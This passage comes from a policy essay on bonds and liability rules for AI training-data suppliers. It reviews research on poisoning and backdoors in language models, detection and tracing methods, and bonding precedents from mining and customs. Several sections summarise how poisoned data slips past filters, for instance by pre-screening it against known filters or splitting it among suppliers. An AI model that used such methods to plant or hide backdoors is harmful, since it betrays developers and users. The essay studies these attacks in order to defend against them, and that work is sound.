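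The researchers then designed an attack the filters could not catch. They instructed a model to love a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer that visibly showed this affection and trained other models on the rest. One of these, GPT-4.1, named the United Kingdom about half the time when asked for its favourite among various things, whereas models trained on clean answers almost never did.

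The two filters caught between 0.1 and 5.1 per cent of the poisoned answers. Even with full information about the attack and its target, they caught at most 5.8 per cent. They flagged a similar share of clean answers, so their results were little better than chance. Having another model rewrite every answer did not reliably stop the attack either. A stronger AI judge might catch more poisoned answers, and the researchers did not test whether human readers would.

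This attack depends on the share of data that is poisoned, and the version with a trigger used a dataset that was half poisoned. Someone who adds a few hundred pages to a web crawl couldn't reach that share, but a firm that sells AI-generated answers could, perhaps because one employee changed the instructions to its model. Those instructions are the clearest evidence of the attack, so a supplier of AI-generated data should have to keep them in its log.

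Another common filter flags text with high perplexity, meaning text that a language model rates as unlikely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a test of this filter with GPT-2, an old model that any supplier can download for free. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, the filter caught 2.8 per cent of the poisoned examples in one set and none in another, because the poisoned text was more predictable than the clean text. A defender who knew this could reverse the filter to flag predictable text, but attackers could then make their text less predictable.

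False alarms are a serious problem in large datasets. A filter that wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean documents will flag 5 million out of 100 million. Even if it catches all 250 poisoned ones, only about one flagged document in 20,000 is poisoned. The supplier can't check all the flagged documents by hand, so it would have to throw them away. That may be acceptable for ordinary web pages but not for a small collection in a rare language.

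### Looking for a backdoor in the trained model

A developer can also examine a model for backdoors after training it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. Research teams wrote software to estimate the chance that a model contained a backdoor, and the organisers tested the software on models the teams had not seen.

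The main score is the probability that the software rates a random backdoored model as more suspicious than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The most successful method, trigger inversion, works backwards from a model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. Some of its results were:

| Models examined | Date of the test | Scores of the teams listed |
|---|---|---|
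| Image classifiers | February 2021 | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Classifiers of positive and negative text | April 2021 | 0.79 to 0.94 |
| Object detectors | February 2023 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic monitors | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

These figures may overstate how well the method works, because the report presents them as successes and says only that the method worked acceptably in more than half of the tests. The perfect score for language models also came from an easy case, in which each backdoor made the model produce a fixed piece of text and worked more than 95 per cent of the time. One winning team used this by trying each possible first token and checking whether the model then gave unusually high probability to the text that followed. A similar scan might find the fixed command that Hu and colleagues planted, but probably not a backdoor that makes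 the model write a different flaw into each program.

The organisers later took four detectors that had earned perfect scores and tried them on a dozen language models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Results varied widely, and the worst detector was close to guessing. In an earlier test on models that answer questions, less reliable backdoors had made little difference to detection, so the problem may not be general. Even an unreliable backdoor can be useful to an attacker if millions of people use the model.

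Some clean models also look as if they have backdoors. For example, an image classifier may learn to associate cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut even though nobody planted it. Reese and colleagues found that such accidental weaknesses often caused false alarms, and that detectors tended to fit the particular models used to develop them. Asking a model questions has similar limits. When Draganov and colleagues did this, they flagged every model with the plain version of their attack, but they also flagged 30 per cent of the results from a clean model. The method did much worse on models with a trigger.

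### What a supplier can test without the buyer's model

Most suppliers never see the model a buyer trains, but they can still check provenance, count words, measure perplexity or use an AI judge. If the data is labelled, they can also look for words that appear suspiciously often with one label. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) points out that this works only for data used to sort text into categories.

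More powerful methods often need a trained model as well as the data. *BhashaGuard* (2026) classes defences that remove poisoned samples as needing both. The image detector in *SCR* (2026) also requires control over the training and a small set of pictures known to be clean. A supplier may have no such set, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) calls removing the poison during training without one "exceptionally difficult". A regulator could help by publishing reference sets for common types of data, if it can be sure they are clean.

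A supplier could train a small model on its own data and check that model for backdoors. Souly and colleagues' results support this idea, because 250 poisoned documents affected their smallest models as much as their largest. But in Hu and colleagues' tests, a 600-million-parameter model ran the malicious command on 13.1 per cent of requests, compared with 92.7 per cent for a 4-billion-parameter model. A small test model might therefore contain only a weak backdoor, which some detectors would miss.

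An attacker could also spread the poison among several suppliers. Suppose each of five suppliers unknowingly holds 50 poisoned documents. That may be too few to create a backdoor in any supplier's test model, and each supplier would have to inspect 5.8 per cent of its data for a 95 per cent chance of drawing a poisoned document. But a developer that buys from all five gets 250 poisoned documents. The developer should therefore have a duty to examine the combined data and the finished model, whatever checks its suppliers have made. It can also limit the damage by checking an agent's commands before they run, which Hu and colleagues consider more practical than trying to guarantee clean data.

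### Naming the checks or asking for reasonable care

A law could list the checks a supplier must make, or it could require reasonable care and leave a regulator or court to decide what that means. The joint guidance prescribes no filtering method, but the agencies say curators should ideally disclose their methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that these work.

A list is easy to follow and inspect, but a supplier can comply without making its data any safer. It could run the GPT-2 filter, catch 2.8 per cent of the poison and truthfully report that it had done the required check. The list would also go out of date, and a supplier would have little reason to adopt a better method before the law changed.

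If a law names the filters that suppliers must use, an attacker could run poisoned data through those filters first and keep only what passes. Draganov and his co-authors created their poisoned datasets this way, keeping only the answers that passed a keyword search and an AI judge.

A duty of reasonable care can change as methods improve, but without an agreed standard suppliers may not know what it requires. A small broker could not be sure whether reading 12,000 documents was enough, or whether it should also have trained a test model. After someone finds a backdoor, an expert can usually name another filter that would have caught it. Cautious suppliers might then spend too much on checks or leave the trade, while careless ones might do too little and expect that nobody could prove it. Suppliers would then no longer have the extra incentive that a fault-based rule can give.

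The law should probably name the checks that still work when attackers know about them, such as published hashes, signatures and append-only logs. For example, an attacker who buys an expired domain gains nothing from knowing that the curator published hashes. But knowing exactly how a filter works helps an attacker a lot, so the law should require suppliers to filter their data without specifying the method.

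The two kinds of duty would differ from trade to trade:

| Supplier | Checks the law could name | What reasonable care could add |
|---|---|---|
| Curator of web addresses | Publish a hash for every file and download the files again at set intervals | Look more closely at domains that have recently changed hands |
| Publisher or other licensor | Sign each release and revision | Search material that outsiders can add, such as readers' comments |
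| Labelling firm | Log and sign each worker's batches | Give some items to several workers and compare their answers |
| Seller of AI-generated data | Log the model and instructions behind each batch | Train a small test model on the data |
| Broker | Verify its sources' signatures and log every change | Inspect a larger share of data from sources it knows little about |

A regulator could test filters by planting its own poisoned files in the data a supplier receives. If it planted 100, the GPT-2 filter would probably find about three. The regulator could keep the files secret and change them regularly, much as TrojAI's organisers tested detectors on hidden models. It would need to record the hash of every planted file so the supplier could remove them all before selling the data. A supplier might still do well on the regulator's files and miss a new kind of attack, so the regulator would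 have to keep up with research.

The law could then presume that a supplier took reasonable care if it made the named checks and its filter found a set share of the planted files. A buyer could overturn the presumption by showing that the supplier had ignored a specific warning, such as a sudden change in a source's files. This would give small suppliers a clear target, and the regulator could raise the required share as filters improve. For now, the regulator would have to set the share separately for each type of poison, because a filter that catches every strange word may catch almost none of the poison written in ordinary prose.

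## Deciding what event lets a buyer claim on the bond

A bond pays out only after someone proves a trigger event. For a data supplier, the event could be harm from a model trained on its data, poison in the files it delivered, or its failure to run a required check. If claimants can rarely prove the event, the bond gives the supplier little reason to be careful.

Suppose a broker sells a developer a collection of programming questions and answers in 2027. The developer filters it, mixes it with data from four other suppliers, and releases a coding model in 2028. In 2030 a customer discovers that the model writes insecure code whenever a certain comment appears. The three trigger events would lead to quite different claims:

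| Trigger event | What someone must prove | When a claim is likely | Main disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm from a poisoned model | The loss, the backdoor behind it, and that the backdoor came from this broker's files | 2030 or later | Which of the five suppliers was responsible, and whether the developer's own handling contributed |
| Poison in delivered data | That a file is poisoned, and that the broker delivered it in that state | Any time after delivery in 2027 | What counts as poison, and whether someone altered the file later |
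| A required check not made | That the broker has no genuine record of the check | The next audit, perhaps within a year | Whether the check was thorough, and whether the record is honest |

### Proving harm

Paying for proved harm fits the purpose of a bond best, because the money goes to people who have lost something. But the developer would have to show that the model has a backdoor and not just an ordinary fault, that the backdoor caused the loss, that particular training files created the backdoor, and that the broker delivered those files already poisoned. Claims also have no natural deadline, because they can arise for as long as anyone uses the model or a later model trained on the same data. If claims had to be made within two years of the sale, the customer in the example would have noticed the problem too late.

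Proving that a supplier caused the loss is harder when several suppliers delivered poisoned documents. Suppose five suppliers each unknowingly delivered 50, and 200 would have been enough to create the backdoor. Each supplier can truthfully say that the attack would have worked without its documents. If the attack needed all 250, every supplier's documents were essential, and a court might hold any of them liable for the whole loss. To find out which is true, someone would have to retrain the model with fewer poisoned documents. The bond's terms could make this test unnecessary by dividing the loss according to how many poisoned documents each supplier delivered.

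The developer's own choices can also affect how much harm poisoned files do. Developers sometimes train more than once on data they consider especially good. If the broker delivered 60 poisoned documents and the developer trained on each one five times, the model was exposed to poisoned text 300 times. The broker could argue that a single pass would have done no harm, and might be right. A filter that removes mostly clean files also raises the share of poison in what remains. A developer that wants to claim for harm should therefore have to keep a record of how it filtered, mixed and repeated each supplier's files.

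### How Poison Forensics works

Researchers have been working on ways to trace a model's behaviour to its training data. An early method comes from Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*. It starts with one known incident, meaning an input and the wrong answer the model gave. The investigator also needs the model and all its training data, and then follows these steps:

1. For each training example, calculate how the model's final layer would change if the model unlearned that example.
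2. Sort the examples into two groups, so that those with similar effects are together.
3. Train a copy of the model to forget one group while remembering everything else. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, that group was innocent, so set it aside.
4. Repeat with the remaining examples until there are no more innocent groups to set aside. The examples left over are the suspected poison.

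The third step works because an attack depends on the poisoned examples, not the clean ones. In one test on small photographs, the model's loss on the attacker's chosen answer was initially 0.09, where a low loss means high confidence. The loss fell to 0.02 when the model forgot an innocent group and rose to 6.91 when it forgot a poisoned one.

Shan and colleagues tried the method on nine combinations of attack and dataset. In every one, at least 98.4 per cent of the examples it flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 per cent of the poisoned examples. The slowest case took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor. An influence function, an older technique that scores examples one at a time, achieved less than 69 per cent on both measures in one of the easier cases.

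The method can also help determine whether poison was involved at all. A model may instead give a wrong answer because it is imperfect or because someone has doctored the input. In those cases, making the model forget either group usually changes the answer, so the method cannot rule out either one and the investigation stops. In the researchers' tests, the method never misclassified such an error as poisoning.

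Attackers who tried to hide from the method mostly spoiled their own attacks. In one test, they made poisoned pictures of faces increasingly similar to clean ones. By the time the share of flagged examples that were really poisoned had fallen to 96 per cent, the attack worked only 28 per cent of the time.

These results are impressive, but they come from models that classify images or detect malicious software. In the image backdoor tests, the attackers usually poisoned a tenth of the training data, far more than an attack on a language model may need. At 98.4 per cent accuracy, about 16 of every 1,000 flagged files would be clean, so a supplier shouldn't forfeit its bond just because a few of its files are flagged. Shan and colleagues also warn of a "false flag" attack, in which someone stages an incident to make an innocent data provider look guilty. They want a person to confirm any accusation,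 and they say that assigning blame requires reliable records of where each file came from.

### Tracing the behaviour of language models

More recent methods can trace backdoors in language models, at least under controlled conditions. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary instructions mixed with a small number of backdoor examples. Their method, RepT, records the model's internal state just before it answers and the change to that state that would make the answer more likely. It then looks for training examples with similar records. At least 99.7 per cent of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were poisoned, while none of the older methods they tested got above 8 per cent.

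A year later, *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, showed how much such results depend on the settings. The team fine-tuned the model Qwen3-8B on science questions, planted a backdoor that worked only in certain contexts, and ranked the training examples with an established method, TracIn. When TracIn measured each example's effect on the model's choice of answer, 95 per cent of the top-ranked twentieth were poisoned, but the share fell to 12 per cent, about the same as random picking, when it measured the effect on the model's explanation.

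Two honest experts could therefore run the same method on the same model and accuse different suppliers. A simpler method in that study, which looks for similar text representations, was twice as likely as chance to pick out harmless examples that happened to contain the backdoor's trigger. A supplier could come under suspicion just because its files included that phrase. To limit such disputes, the bond's terms could name a neutral laboratory and require it to choose its method before it sees which supplier's files are involved.

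Retraining a model without the suspect examples gives better evidence than ranking them. Li and colleagues removed the tenth of the data that TracIn, at its best setting, had ranked highest, and then retrained the model. The backdoor's success rate fell from 81 per cent to about 5 per cent, and the model did about as well as before on ordinary questions. This shows that the removed examples included the cause, but not that all of them contributed, because about one in six was clean.

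Tracing can now cover large fine-tuning datasets. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) analysed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They compared how each example would change a model with how examples of unsafe answers would change it. They tested this method on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, like the one in the experiment by Betley and others described earlier, and it only partly separated bad examples from good ones. Given one insecure example and one similar but secure example, it scored the insecure one higher 60 per cent of the time with one model and 87 per cent with another, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. That may be accurate enough for cleaning a dataset, but it is much too weak to justify a claim on a supplier's bond.

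Reddy and colleagues also found that harmless-looking data can make a model less safe. Removing the fifth of a public dataset that was most closely aligned with unsafe answers cut the success of one attack on models' safety training by up to 22 per cent. The removed data included arithmetic word problems and records of software tools failing. A supplier of word problems could therefore influence a model's bad behaviour without anyone having tampered with its files, so a claimant who used a high score as evidence of influence would still have to show that the data was poisoned.

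All three language-model studies traced behaviour to fine-tuning data. Pretraining datasets are much bigger. The one Hu and colleagues poisoned in the experiment described earlier had about 500 million documents. At the speed Reddy and colleagues achieved, scoring them all would take about 530 hours, or three weeks, though long documents or a larger model would take longer. A developer with a serious claim could manage that. Picking out a few hundred poisoned documents from so many would be harder, because false alarms would far outnumber them, as they do with filters. Retraining a large model from scratch to confirm the result could cost more than the bond is worth.

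For now, these methods can help an investigator decide which files to check. They could support a claim if the developer fine-tuned a model on data from a few known suppliers, kept the files, and could afford to retrain without the suspect ones. They are unlikely to settle a claim about a model pretrained on much of the web.

### Rigged evidence

A developer that claims for harm has usually trained the model itself, which gives it a chance to cheat. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) showed in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* that a dishonest trainer can adjust a model so that a chosen training example appears to be the most influential. On three image datasets, this worked for 64 to 88 per cent of the examples they tried and lowered the model's accuracy by no more than three percentage points. They were considering a trainer who wants to inflate the price of certain data, but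 a developer might use a similar trick to shift the blame to whichever supplier has the largest bond.

The models tested were small and simple, and nobody knows how easily the trick would work on a large language model. Still, it would be hard to detect without access to the training process or its logs. A developer making a claim should have to give a neutral examiner access to both, and the examiner could repeat at least part of the training.

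Suppliers can also manipulate the scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), data providers altered their data to increase payments based on attribution scores, and one attack raised those payments by 185 to 643 per cent. In *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026) studied several organisations training one model together. A single participant could raise its own score and lower most of the others' by adding a little synthetic data, without a drop in accuracy that would reveal the manipulation.

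These scores measured how useful each party's data was, and the attackers wanted credit for theirs. A supplier trying to escape blame for a backdoor would have a different and perhaps harder task. But the results are a good reason not to divide a loss among suppliers in proportion to their attribution scores. A count of the poisoned files that each supplier signed for would be harder to rig.

A buyer has to name a supplier to claim on a bond. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for finding the participants responsible after a poisoned model gives a wrong answer. The method worked well on five standard datasets, but it was designed for federated learning, in which each participant keeps its data and sends only updates to the model. A developer that buys data in bulk normally pools it before training,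 so it doesn't receive a separate update from each supplier. It would have to label every file with its source instead.

### Finding poison in the delivered files

A buyer could also claim as soon as it finds poison in the data, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. It would need to show that the file is poisoned and that the supplier delivered it that way, but it would not have to trace the model's behaviour.

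The hashes and signatures described earlier settle the second point. Suppose the broker signs a list of hashes, one for each file, when it delivers the collection in 2027. If the developer finds a suspicious file in 2030, it can check whether the file's hash is on the list. A match shows that the broker delivered exactly that file. If there is no match, someone changed the file afterwards or it came from somewhere else, and the broker owes nothing. The check still works if the developer has mixed the collection with other data, provided it has kept the original files. It also works after filtering, which removes files without altering the rest.

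Agreeing on what counts as poison is harder. A document containing instructions for an agent to install a program from an unknown server is fairly clear evidence. But in the study by Draganov and colleagues, the answers that made a model express love for the United Kingdom each looked harmless. In such cases, a neutral laboratory could train a small model with and without the suspect files to see whether they cause the strange behaviour. This would be affordable for a fine-tuning dataset, though a small model may not pick up a backdoor that works on a large one.

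This trigger event could also tempt a dishonest buyer to post a doctored page where the broker is likely to collect it, wait for the delivery, and then pretend to discover the poison. To remove the temptation, the bond could pay only the proven cost of removing the files and repairing the model. The bond should probably also set a deadline for claims, since buyers who know they have two years to claim will test data soon after it arrives. However, a backdoor that comes to light only through use, as in the example, would often be found after the deadline.

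Poison is easier to find than harm is to trace, so a bond that pays out when poison is found can be smaller and have the same effect. In the earlier example, a $40,000 check lowered the yearly probability of harm by two percentage points. If only one case in five was traceable, the check was worthwhile only for a supplier that stood to lose at least $10 million. Now suppose that half of all poisoned deliveries never cause harm, so the check lowers the probability of a poisoned delivery by four points, and that buyers find and prove half of these deliveries. The supplier then needs to stand to lose $40,000 ÷ (0.04 × 0.5), or $2 million. This is a fifth of the earlier amount, but still four times what the example supplier owns.

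A careful supplier could also lose its bond over an attack that no available check would have caught. The law could excuse a supplier that made every required check, but then the buyer and supplier would again be arguing about the checks.

### Deposits that depend on a test

The closest thing to a direct trial of bonds for data comes from two Microsoft researchers, Harris and Waggoner (2019). In *Decentralized & Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, they proposed that anyone who adds data to a shared model put down a deposit, which a program on a public blockchain would hold. They described two ways to decide who gets the money back.

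One way to decide is to use a test set. A sponsor puts up a reward and commits to test questions that contributors cannot see in full. Each contributor stakes one unit of currency and adds data, and a program updates the model. At the end, the sponsor reveals the questions and the program measures how much each contribution changed the model's error. If someone's data lowered the error from 0.40 to 0.35, they get the stake back plus 0.05. If the next person's data raised it from 0.35 to 0.45, they lose 0.10 of the stake. The program repeats this calculation to pay out a larger reward, but a contributor whose balance falls below one unit drops out, so no contributor can lose more than the stake.

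Using test results to decide claims requires a test set with correct answers. A sponsor could write questions with wrong answers, secretly contribute data to match, and collect the deposits of honest contributors whose data appeared to make the model worse. Harris and Waggoner therefore have the sponsor split the test set into 100 parts and publish a hash of each. The program then picks ten at random for the sponsor to reveal before anyone contributes. Any unspent reward stays locked up, so the sponsor can't profit by making everyone fail. These rules should expose a test set that is mostly false, but if the sponsor tampered with just one part, there is a 90 per cent chance that contributors would not see it before contributing.

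The other method needs no test set and is the only one the researchers simulated. A contributor submits a labelled example and pays a deposit. If the model's prediction still matches the label after a waiting period, the contributor gets the deposit back. If it doesn't, contributors whose own data has already passed this check can claim shares of the deposit.

Harris (2020), in *Analysis of Models for Decentralized and Collaborative AI on Blockchain*, tested this version on three tasks: spotting fake news, telling cycling from running, and judging whether film reviews were positive. Each simulation had one honest contributor and one saboteur, with equal starting funds. The saboteur always gave the wrong label and was willing to pay deposits about twice as large, but submitted data less often. In every simulation the honest contributor made a profit and the saboteur lost money, including most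 or all of its funds on the film reviews. The models generally stayed accurate, although one became much less accurate several times on the cycling and running data before recovering.

Deposits can make crude sabotage expensive, at least in a simulation with two contributors and very simple models. The honest contributor probably helped produce this result by checking the model's accuracy and submitting less when it was low. Harris leaves open how much honest contributors would have to spend to hold off a much richer saboteur.

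Neither paper tested a backdoor, and either version would probably return the attacker's deposit. A test set contains ordinary questions, which a backdoored model answers correctly. The Qwen model that Li and colleagues poisoned got about 94 per cent of ordinary questions right, yet its backdoor worked 81 per cent of the time. A sponsor could catch the attack by including the trigger in the test, but only if it already knew the trigger. The version without a test set is even easier to exploit. Once a model has learned the backdoor, it agrees with the poisoned label, so the attacker gets a refund unless another contributor notices the bad example and corrects it before the waiting period ends.

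### Paying for a missed check

If a missed check lets the buyer claim on the bond, nobody has to find a backdoor or explain where it came from. An auditor asks the supplier for its log, signatures and filter results, and compares them with what the law requires. The supplier should have to produce these records, and a missing record should count as a missed check, because otherwise a careless firm could protect itself by keeping no records.

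Most of the other disputes disappear too. If a developer buys from five suppliers, each is responsible only for its own checks. It doesn't matter whether the buyer filtered, repeated or mixed the data, or whether someone altered it after delivery. The audit can take place within months of the sale, while the supplier is still in business and its staff remember what they did.

The forfeit needed for a missed check depends on the chance that an audit catches the omission. That chance would be 25 per cent a year if, for example, auditors visited half of all suppliers and recognised half of the omissions. A supplier that skips the $40,000 check and would forfeit $160,000 if caught then expects to lose 0.25 × $160,000, or $40,000, the same as the check costs. Any larger forfeit makes it cheaper to do the check. A small bond would be enough to guarantee the forfeit.

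Auditors' mistakes raise the required forfeit. Suppose auditors also wrongly accuse 5 per cent of the suppliers that made the check. Making the check then lowers the chance of a forfeit by only 20 percentage points, so the forfeit must rise to $200,000. A careful supplier would lose an average of $10,000 a year to false accusations, which is a good reason to allow appeals.

The law must also specify who receives the money. A buyer that learns of a missed check may have lost only the cost of having it done late. The buyer could reasonably recover that cost, perhaps about $40,000, with the regulator receiving the rest of the forfeited money. If the buyer received the full amount, it would have a reason to look for clerical errors.

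### When the check becomes a formality

This trigger event is weak because it rewards suppliers for making the check, whether or not their data is clean. Suppose the rules require a supplier to read a sample of 12,000 documents. Reading each one for two minutes costs $40,000, as in the earlier example. Reading each one for ten seconds costs about $3,300, and the log still records that someone opened them all. A supplier also gains nothing by making a better check that is not on the list, even if it notices something odd about one of its sources.

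The regulator could make skimming riskier by planting poisoned documents in the sample, as it might do to test filters. Suppose it plants 20, of which a careful reader recognises half and a hurried one only a tenth. If the pass mark is five, about 96 per cent of hurried readers would fail, compared with 0.6 per cent of careful ones. If every supplier took this test each year, a forfeit of about $39,000 would make careful reading worthwhile. The recognition rates are invented, and suppliers would learn to look for the kinds of poison that the regulator plants. But whether a supplier forfeits the money would depend at least partly on how well it checks.

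A missed-check forfeit also does little for victims. A buyer with a $20 million loss would get little from a supplier that had skipped a check and nothing from one that had made them all. A single bond could therefore cover more than one event. A supplier that skipped a check would forfeit a fixed sum. A buyer that found poison in a signed file could recover the cost of removing it. The discovery would also prompt an immediate audit of the supplier, since that is when a missed check is most likely to have mattered. The bond could also pay a court judgment for harm if the supplier had no money. Few buyers would win such a judgment, but one that fine-tuned a model on a single supplier's data and kept all the files might well prove its case.

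## Setting the size of the bond

How large a bond must be depends on what the money is for. If a supplier forfeits it for skipping a check, the amount only has to make skipping cost more than checking. If the bond pays for repairing a buyer's model, it has to match the cost of the repair, which may be many times larger. Governments that require bonds in other trades fix the amount in four main ways:

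| Method | Example | What the regulator must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat sum | $50,000 for Canadian customs brokers, $75,000 for American freight brokers | Almost nothing about the firm | A firm with two buyers posts as much as one with 200 |
| Share of yearly business | American importers' bonds | The firm's past business, and how closely it tracks possible losses | A new firm has no past business |
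| Estimate of the cost of repair | Mine reclamation bonds | What work a repair would involve and what a contractor would charge | The firm usually prepares the estimate itself |
| Risk score | Extra bonds for American importers who seem likely to default | Which features of a firm have predicted losses before | It needs a record of past losses |

### Mine bonds in British Columbia

An estimate of the repair cost is the most thorough method. British Columbia uses it for mines, and its stated aim is to hold the full cost of reclaiming each one, which means making the land safe and usable again. Weber, Otruba and colleagues (2026), in *Next Steps for Responsible Mining*, describe how the province arrives at a figure:

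1. The company plans the work, such as removing buildings, replanting and treating polluted water.
2. It estimates what independent contractors would charge for each task in each year, because the province would have to hire them if the company failed. It uses current quotes if it can get them, and otherwise a published guide to equipment rates.
3. It prepares the estimate for two cases, one covering the next five years of mining and the other the mine's whole life. Both include 100 years of costs.
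4. It adds an allowance for surprises and converts the total to a present value, meaning the sum that would pay all the future costs if someone invested it today.
5. A provincial official sets the bond, usually at the highest present value in the first five years.

The fourth step can change the answer a lot. Suppose a closed mine will need $1 million of water treatment every year for a century. The present value of that treatment is about $43 million if invested money earns 2 per cent a year, but about $20 million if it earns 5 per cent.

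In March 2024 the province held C$4.13 billion against estimated costs of C$4.46 billion, or about 93 per cent. The gap is fairly small and has narrowed since the province adopted a stricter policy. But the estimates may be too low. For a group of coal mines in the Elk Valley, the province holds about C$1.9 billion, while a consultant estimated the real cost at C$6.4 billion or more. If the consultant is right, the province holds only about half of what it needs for all its mines.

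Wildsight, an environmental group that campaigns for larger bonds, commissioned both the consultant's review and the report by Weber and colleagues, so the C$6.4 billion figure comes from one side of the debate. The Mining Association of British Columbia considers the province's requirements among the strictest in the world. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right, because the province generally keeps companies' cost estimates confidential.

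Weber and colleagues identify several other reasons why the bonds fall short. The official may raise a bond when a mine's expected costs rise, but the law doesn't require it. A mine with proven reserves can also qualify for a smaller bond, a discount that is meant to encourage exploration and doesn't depend on the clean-up cost. In Nevada, by contrast, the law requires full bonding, the public can see the cost estimates, and regulators review them at least every three years.

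A data regulator could copy Nevada's practice fairly easily by publishing each supplier's repair estimate. Buyers know far more about retraining than a regulator does, so they could point out when an estimate was too low. The supplier could leave out its customers' names.

### Whether a government should ask for the full cost

Davis and Yang (2021), in *Why don’t environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, show that a government trying to maximise its revenue may reasonably set a bond below the full cost of reclamation.

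Suppose, to use invented figures, that a mine would pay the government $50 million in royalties and cost $30 million to reclaim. The company can raise a $15 million bond but not a $30 million one, and will drop the project if the larger bond is required. If there is a one in five chance that the company goes bankrupt and leaves the site to the government, the smaller bond leaves $15 million of the reclamation cost uncovered, for an average loss of 0.2 × $15 million, or $3 million. By accepting that risk, the government collects $50 million that it would otherwise lose.

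This reasoning needs care when applied to data suppliers, because their regulator collects no royalties to set against the risk. The benefit of a smaller bond would go to suppliers who stay in business, developers who get more data, and the public if the models improve. Those benefits are real but hard to measure, and the people harmed may not be the people who gain. Still, Shavell's model, described earlier, also supports less than full cover, without assuming that the government wants revenue.

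A regulator that sets a bond below the full estimated loss should say so and publish the estimate alongside the bond amount. Otherwise buyers may assume the bond would cover the whole loss.

### The importer's bond

American customs officials base the size of a bond on an importer's past payments, which takes much less work than an engineer's estimate. A regular importer must hold a bond worth 10 per cent of the duties, taxes and fees it paid over the previous twelve months, or $50,000 if that is more. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's guide *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The New Customs Enforcement Realities* (2026), an importer that paid $900,000 would generally need a bond of $90,000. One that paid $250,000 would need the $50,000 minimum, because 10 per cent of its payments is only $25,000.

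The formula works badly for antidumping duties, which the United States charges on goods sold at unfairly low prices, and for countervailing duties, which it charges on goods that a foreign government has subsidised. The importer pays an estimate when the goods arrive, and the Commerce Department may take years to set the final rate. Suppose an importer brings in $1 million of goods at an estimated rate of 10 per cent. It pays $100,000 and posts the minimum bond. If the final rate is 60 per cent, it owes another $500,000, and the bond covers a tenth of that.

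Such increases are common. *International Trade* (2006), by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reports that rates had risen in a third of the cases customs officials examined and had more than doubled in some. Bonds were too small to cover 83 per cent of the unpaid bills the customs agency was preparing to write off.

About $2.3 billion in antidumping and countervailing duties was unpaid in May 2015 on goods imported since fiscal year 2001, according to GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2016). Twenty importers owed about half of it. Most of the twenty had stopped importing before their first bill for these duties arrived, so the customs agency could no longer make them post a larger bond as a condition of importing. By 2019 the unpaid total had grown to $4.5 billion, although most importers had paid and the government had collected more than $20 billion over the same period,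 according to GAO's *Antidumping and Countervailing Duties* (2019).

The bonds recovered very little from the worst debtors. *CBP Did Not Maximize Its Revenue Collection Efforts for Delinquent Debt* (2018), a report by the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, covers 16 cases, nearly all of which involved these special duties. The importers owed $189 million. Their bonds totaled $1.45 million, of which the customs agency had collected $247,000. One importer owed $31.6 million and had a $50,000 bond.

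Some of the loss was unrelated to the size of the bond. In one case, a $50,000 claim was lost between two offices, and the six-year limit for collecting from the surety passed before anyone noticed. But even if the agency had collected every bond in full, it would have recovered less than 1 per cent of the debt. An official told the inspectors that the formula, which dates from 1991, is meant to manage risk and not to cover every dollar.

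A data bond based on last year's sales would have the same weakness. A new broker could sell a large poisoned collection in its first year with only the minimum bond, and close before a buyer found the poison.

### Larger bonds for shrimp importers

In July 2004 the customs agency announced a new formula that set bigger bonds for importers of farmed food and seafood subject to these duties, and it chose shrimp as the test case. Shrimp imports were worth about $3 billion a year and faced estimated antidumping duties of 26 to 349 per cent. Shrimp had previously been free of duty, so three-quarters of shrimp importers held only the minimum bond.

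The new formula increased an importer's bond by the value of its previous year's imports multiplied by the duty rate. An importer that had brought in $1 million of shrimp at a duty rate of 40 per cent had to add $400,000 to its $50,000 bond, making it nine times as large.

In February 2005 the agency wrote to about 200 importers and gave them 30 days to comply. Most did not, and hundreds asked for a reduction. Officials refused at first, then began to grant reductions under rules they had not written down. GAO found that officials used different periods of data for different firms and withdrew some increases based on a single month's imports.

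The agency had estimated the extra premiums importers would pay, but not the collateral. Sureties typically wanted collateral for the full amount of the bond, which tied up importers' money for years. Importers told GAO that this hurt them more than the premiums did, and that smaller firms were leaving the trade. The number of importers barely changed, from 553 in the first half of 2005 to 550 a year later, but the largest 25 increased their share of imports from 26.3 to 30.9 per cent. The duties and other conditions were also changing, so the bonds may not have caused this shift.

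Some importers avoided the bond by making their foreign suppliers the official importers, and those suppliers often had no assets in the United States that the government could seize. If bonds for data suppliers were very large, an American broker might similarly arrange for a foreign firm to make the sale.

It is hard to tell how well the larger bonds protected revenue. The agency estimated that they would cover a rise of up to 85 per cent in duty rates, compared with 28 per cent under the old formula. The Southern Shrimp Alliance, which represents American producers and supported the policy, published two very different figures for uncollected duties. Its *Continuous Bonding Requirements Necessary to Enforce U.S. Trade Laws* reports that less than 15 per cent of shrimp duties had gone uncollected in total, against nearly 40 per cent for all products under such duties since 2003. But its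 *CBP Removes Enhanced Bonding Requirements on Shrimp Imports* puts the uncollected share at more than half for fiscal year 2008. Neither figure shows how much would have gone uncollected with ordinary bonds.

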